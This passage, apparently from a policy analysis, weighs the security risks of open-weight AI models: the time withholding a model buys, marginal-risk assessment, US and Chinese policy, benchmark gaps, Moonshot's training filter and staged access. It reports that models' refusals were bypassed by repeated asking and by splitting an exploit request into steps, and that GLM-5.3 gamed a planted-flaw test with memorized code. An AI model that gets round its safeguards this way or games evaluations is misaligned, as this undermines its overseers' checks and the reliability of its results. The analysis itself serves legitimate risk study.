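Commey's illustrative delays in getting a comparable model are 1.05 years for sophisticated attackers and 1.43 years for defenders. After a model had been withheld for one year, 39% of these attackers and 50% of defenders would still lack a comparable one. Publishing the model at the start would therefore have helped a larger share of defenders than of sophisticated attackers. But opportunistic criminals may have no substitute, in which case publication would help nearly all of them. Whether publication does more good than harm depends on what each group does with the model. Commey lists the delays and the harm from these newly equipped criminals among the quantities nobody has measured.

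A developer can also give defenders the model first and publish it later. This helps only if defenders have protections in place before attackers find a substitute and before publication. If defenders need D years on average, attackers need A years, and the head start lasts w years, the chance that a given defender finishes in time is:

A/(A + D) × (1 − e^(−w/D − w/A))

Suppose defenders need six months on average to patch, and attackers need 1.05 years on average to find a substitute for an unpublished model. A six-month head start gives defenders a 52% chance of patching before attackers have the model or a substitute. Never publishing the model raises this only to 68%, because attackers may still find a substitute first. Halving the average patching time while keeping the six-month head start raises it to 74%, more than any further delay could achieve in this example.

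### The marginal risk of a model that finds flaws

Kapoor and colleagues proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, the harm they add beyond what people could already do with closed models or older technology. Their framework has six steps, and one of the cases they worked through in February 2024 was automated vulnerability detection. Much of what they found then has changed:

| Step | Kapoor and colleagues' assessment in 2024 | The situation in late 2026 |
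|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Hackers, small groups and states find flaws automatically | AI agents also write exploits and carry out attacks |
| Existing risk without open models | Attackers have fuzzers and Metasploit | Some attackers can also get access to hosted models |
| Existing defenses | Layered security, bug bounties and defenders' own scans | Many defenders have better models, but also long backlogs |
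| Evidence of added risk | No known case of criminals using open models to find flaws | An attacker used one on PaperCut, though the flaws were already public |
| Ease of defending against the new risk | AI improves fuzzing and malware analysis | AI finds flaws faster than people fix them |
| Uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders keep better tools and invest in using them, and better models don't upset the balance | Defenders' best tools are still better, but many projects lack the staff to act on the results |

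A 2024 assessment rated the marginal risk of releasing model weights as low. That was reasonable at the time, but it no longer holds for unskilled attackers, who can now download a model that uses published flaws to break into systems. Open models probably add much less to the abilities of a government agency that has its own experts and exploits.

Whether the open-source security argument applies to a new model depends on what people can already download. Publishing a model no better than Kimi K3 adds little to what is already available. Publishing one as good as GPT-6 Sol would add much more, since Sol found about six times as many flaws in Windows as the best open-weight model in the same test. Open models do catch up, and in July AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put them four to seven months behind closed ones. That delay is useful mainly if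 defenders fix the flaws such a model would find before criminals can download one.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that comparing each model only with the previous one can miss how small increases in risk add up. If ten releases each raise the risk by 5%, which any one developer might call negligible, the total risk rises by 63%. Kapoor and colleagues also say that their framework isn't a complete guide to release decisions, because it doesn't weigh the risks against the benefits or account for unforeseen dangers.

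*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still don't systematically compare a model with existing alternatives. OpenAI came closer to doing this with its open-weight gpt-oss models, testing versions fine-tuned for misuse before it released the models in August 2025. On a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons, the larger model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model and about the same as open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). OpenAI concluded that the release could still add some new capability, and went ahead.

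### From monitoring to testing

The American government's main study of the question also predates these changes. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, or NTIA (2024), part of the Commerce Department, recommended monitoring the risks of open models and preparing to act, without restricting the models, because there was too little evidence of marginal risk to justify restrictions. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* also considered restricting the release of weights and accepting or promoting openness. FedScoop explained that monitoring meant collecting evidence, possibly through compulsory audits, and developing benchmarks that could trigger action. The agency kept open the option of restricting future models and acknowledged that its report gave "relatively little insight" into them.

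Mythos Preview revived the argument in April 2026. Some people feared that an open-weight equivalent would arrive before defenders had secured the world's software. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert replied in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that they were turning a set of unknowns into a broad policy that could leave defenders less prepared. He noted that people had given similar warnings about GPT-2, whose full weights OpenAI held back for about nine months in 2019. The comparison is a fair warning about false alarms, but it is limited because GPT-2 couldn't break into computer systems.

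The July letter makes the strongest recent case for openness. It concedes that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

Anthropic didn't sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never wanted a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He disputed the letter's claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop and necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main counterexample was biology, where an attacker might quickly make a dangerous virus but a defense would take years. He wants all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to undergo mandatory safety tests before release.

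Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, while many signatories sell chips, cloud services or products that benefit from cheap open models. Google and OpenAI signed although most of their own models are closed. Amodei's position is stronger on the evidence about software flaws, because it leaves the balance between attackers and defenders to be tested for each model. The open-source software precedent can't show what that balance is, since it mostly concerns the safety of the published code itself.

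In August 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the US administration would ask companies to submit closed models with leading hacking abilities for voluntary testing before release, but would exempt American open-weight models (Ramkumar, 2026, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*). Testing before release matters more for open models, because a company can restrict or withdraw a hosted model if a problem appears later, but can't take back weights that others have downloaded. The exemption still has some logic, since closed models usually reach a new level of capability first.

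American rules also have limited reach, because most capable open-weight models are Chinese. Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the United States should build safer open models so that users have an alternative. China hasn't settled its own policy. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi Jinping called in July for both openness and "security and controllability". If China tightens its rules, they will apply to future releases, but copies of Kimi K3 that people have already downloaded will keep working.

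## What downloadable models change for attackers and defenders

In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model. The company trained it to find flaws by letting it practice in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). That April, Anthropic had restricted who could use Mythos Preview so that defenders could act before attackers had similar models. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that "those models have now arrived".

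### What private use gives each side

Developers can't supervise a model once its weights are public, so they have to rely on the refusals they trained into it. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but the same techniques all failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused one of AISI's tasks, but complied when the testers asked a few more times.

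In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe thinks criminals gain mainly because a private agent can help with many parts of their work. One person could direct teams of agents to break into networks and spread through them. The PaperCut attacker did something similar.

Defenders can use the same privacy to scan unpublished code without showing it to an AI company. Open-weight models are also cheap. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI put the cost at $6.12 per task for GLM-5.2 and $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6.

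But a maintainer can't easily have both the privacy and the low price. AISI's figures use the prices that model developers charge for their own hosted services, where every request runs on the developer's machines. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters. That makes it much smaller than Kimi K3, but still far too big for a volunteer's own computer.

### How far behind downloadable models are

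In October 2026 Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared open and closed models for Epoch AI. The comparison uses an index that combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one score. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give these results:

| Model | Weights | Released in 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | March | 157 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | August | 160 |
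| GPT-5.5 | Closed | April | 162 |
| Mythos Preview | Closed | April | 165 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | Closed | Leaders in October | 171 |

GLM-5.3 falls between the best closed models of March and April, which were six to seven months old by mid-October. The gap between release dates is shorter, since Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in late August, five to six months after GPT-5.4 came out. A gap measured to the present keeps growing until somebody releases a better open model.

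Most of the benchmarks give a model a description of a flaw and test whether it can exploit it. In CyberGym, for example, the model gets a description of one of 1,507 old flaws and must produce an input that crashes the program. The best models had nearly maxed out every benchmark Epoch AI knew of for finding flaws in source code. The gap of six to seven months is therefore mainly in writing exploits, and the gap in finding flaws could be different. Mantell and Stewart also warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

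Government testers got similar results for GLM-5.2, which came out in June. AISI found it about level with Claude Opus 4.6, which is four months older, on short tasks. On simulated network attacks, it was about level with Opus 4.5, which is seven months older. CAISI (2026), the US government's center for testing AI models, also found it about level with Opus 4.6. For most of 2025, AISI had measured open models trailing by six to ten months, so they seem to have been catching up.

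Open-weight models may be closer to the best closed models in general ability than in cybersecurity. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's successor to Kimi K3, 93 days behind the best closed models on 3 December. This figure comes from a newer model and different tests, so it doesn't show that the gap in cybersecurity has shrunk.

A gap of a few months can mean a large difference in what a model can do. In the simulated 32-step corporate attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading American models reached 28.5, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The British and American testers still judged Kimi K3 able to attack small, weakly defended companies by itself once somebody gave it access to their networks.

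### The model or the software around it?

Niels Provos introduced the 27-year-old flaw into OpenBSD when he committed its new TCP code in November 1998. In an August 2026 article for APNIC, the Asia-Pacific registry for internet addresses, he describes finding it again with commercially available models. He argues that finding such flaws depends heavily on the software that organizes the search and doesn't require restricted models like Mythos Preview.

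In Provos's own software, IronCurtain, one agent decides what to try next. It never reads the code and relies on a running log of what the other agents have learned. When Provos ran an early version on the old TCP code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the flaw but couldn't demonstrate it. With some guidance from Provos, Claude Opus 4.6 then wrote a small fuzzer, found the exact numbers that trigger the flaw, and crashed a running copy of OpenBSD.

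This was much easier than Carlini and colleagues' search of the whole system, because Provos knew which code held the flaw. According to Epoch AI, the security startup AISLE has similarly claimed that even some small open models can recognize several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. That claim also leaves out the work of finding the right code.

Provos's later runs are better evidence for his argument. After improving the software, he switched its model to GLM 5.1, an older open-weight model from Z.ai, and ran it on a widely used library. Without steering, it found an eighteen-year-old flaw. His runs with GLM 5.1 used 27 million tokens on average, compared with about 10 million for the Claude models. Each still cost about as much as a run with Sonnet, which was $30, while a run with Opus cost $150.

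The model still mattered, and Provos writes that its quality "sets the floor" for what the software can get out of it. He turned to the stronger Opus 4.7 to work out how serious the library flaw was, and a smaller model he tried couldn't run the search at all.

In larger searches of whole projects, Z.ai reported finding 2,436 flaws in 269 projects with GLM-5.3 and rated 1,097 of them medium or high in severity (SC Media, *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities*, 2026). An open-weight model can clearly search at scale, but the total doesn't show how many flaws a better model would have found in the same code. In Kim and colleagues' Windows test, which does allow that comparison, the open-weight models were far behind GPT-6 Sol.

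The advantage of a better model probably depends on how well others have already searched the code. Curl's developers had used several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview, which found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Their lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI says some of the surge in reported flaws this spring may have come from the extra money Project Glasswing put into searching.

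Tests on open-source code can also make a model that has memorized the code look better at finding flaws than it is. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, describes a test in which the security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs for GLM-5.3 to find. Memorized code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model can find a planted flaw by comparing the altered code with the original it has memorized, but this doesn't help with a flaw that was in the original, like the one in OpenBSD. Irregular has seen closed models use memorized code too.

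### What Moonshot's filter removed

A developer who can't supervise a model after release can try to make it less dangerous beforehand. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro so that the model would not extend what freely available models can do. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real flaws:

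| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (another open-weight model) | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Without the filter, K3.1 Pro would have gained 57 percentage points over Kimi K3. The filter reduced that gain by 9.5 points, about a sixth. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more training across hundreds of kinds of task. Much of its improvement at writing exploits therefore probably came from getting better at programming and at long, difficult tasks in general. A developer can't filter out those general skills without making the model worse at the work its customers want.

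Z.ai had a similar experience with GLM-5.3. The model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" during this later stage of training, according to its download page, *GLM-5.3*. But Z.ai also trained GLM-5.3 on hacking tasks, so Moonshot's comparison is better evidence that hacking ability comes with general skill.

The filter looks more effective if we count failures, which doubled from 9.5% to 19%. An attacker can get around that by trying again or by downloading DeepSeek's model, which did better on the same test. They could also fine-tune K3.1 Pro on the kind of material that Moonshot left out. The filter still met Moonshot's stated aim. Without it, K3.1 Pro would have beaten DeepSeek's score by almost five points and so added some marginal risk in Kapoor and colleagues' sense.

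Filtering probably hurts defenders too, because the filtered model will produce fewer of the working exploits that help maintainers check reports quickly. Moonshot's test measures only exploitation, so it doesn't show whether the filter also made the model worse at finding or fixing flaws. Defenders can switch to DeepSeek's model, as attackers can, so neither side loses much.

### How much got fixed during the head start

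Anthropic gave its partners Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. If open-weight models are six to seven months behind, a comparable one was due between early October and early November. By 2 November, maintainers had patched about an eighth (629) of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported to them.

The end date of the head start is debatable. Fasano and colleagues treat GLM-5.3 as comparable to Mythos Preview, which would mean the head start ended in late August, after less than five months. But in October, GLM-5.3 still scored below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend when it came out, so open models could take longer than usual to match it.

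The choice of date hardly affects the result. If reports and patches arrived at a steady pace between Anthropic's May and November updates, maintainers had patched about 11% of the reported bugs by late August. The share rose slowly because Anthropic kept sending new reports.

By the time people could download a model of roughly this ability, more than 4,000 reported flaws still had no patch, and Anthropic had many more candidate flaws still to report.

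The head start may still have helped defenders. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, attackers would have had it before maintainers had patched any of these flaws. Many of the unpatched flaws were minor or recently reported, and the count leaves out what Glasswing's partners fixed in their own products. An attacker with GLM-5.3 also wouldn't find every flaw that Anthropic's models found.

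A longer head start would have helped only a little. Maintainers were patching about 100 of Anthropic's reported flaws a month, so each extra month would have let them fix about 2% of the total.

Nathan Lambert, who had dismissed fears about an open-weight Mythos as fearmongering, argued this autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights in April. He had expected a release to speed up attacks that were coming anyway, not to cause a sudden jump in risk. A wave of serious flaws in PHP, GitLab and other widely used software followed, which people called Black October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view, but he is nervous about it and doubts that "fine" is the right word for the expensive changes ahead.

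It is too early to say whether he's right. A wave of published flaws can mean defenders are finding more of them, and it isn't clear how much AI contributed to the attacks on PHP. But downloadable models can now build serious attacks. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used GLM-5.3 to turn published fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. As Lambert points out, an attacker would still have to get people to visit a malicious website.

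### Who gets the strongest models

Staged access means giving a model to selected defenders first. Z.ai limited GLM-5.3 to selected security partners for two weeks, then published the weights. OpenAI and Anthropic require organizations to register for access to their most capable hacking models, and have set no end date for that requirement. Two weeks is enough to test a model's safeguards, but at the recent pace maintainers would patch only about 45 of the flaws Anthropic has reported in that time.

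Longer restrictions give defenders more time, but only some defenders get the model. Small companies such as Cal.com went without Mythos Preview. Z.ai cites this kind of exclusion to argue for open weights. Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that the company wants open-source developers and small security teams to have advanced tools too. Z.ai benefits commercially if these groups choose its models, but it is right that they tend to be left out.

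By October anyone could pay for closed models that scored higher than Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index. But the public versions have safeguards that can also stop legitimate work. Provos asked a Claude model for an exploit so that he could judge how serious his library flaw was, and the model refused. He then broke the job into seven steps, and it completed two before refusing again. An attacker with an open-weight model wouldn't have faced these refusals.

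To test the American models' full ability, CAISI switched off their safeguards when it measured the gap between them and Kimi K3. People without special access can't do that, so for work the safeguards block, the best model they can use may be an open-weight one.

Restricting Mythos for even a few months is useful to defenders who can find and fix flaws in that time. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, June 2026) therefore goes too far in arguing that progress in open models had already made it pointless to debate the restrictions. They do the most good if the developer also helps people outside the group selected for access.

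An AI developer can search other people's code for bugs and send them the results without giving them the model. Anthropic's reports and its OSS Scanner service do this for open-source projects, including some whose maintainers have never had access to Mythos. A small company with closed code can't use that service, and outsiders can't scan its source code unasked, so it has to pay for its own scans, using whatever models it can get. This further cost of closing the code falls mainly on companies like Cal.com, which are too small to be chosen as partners.
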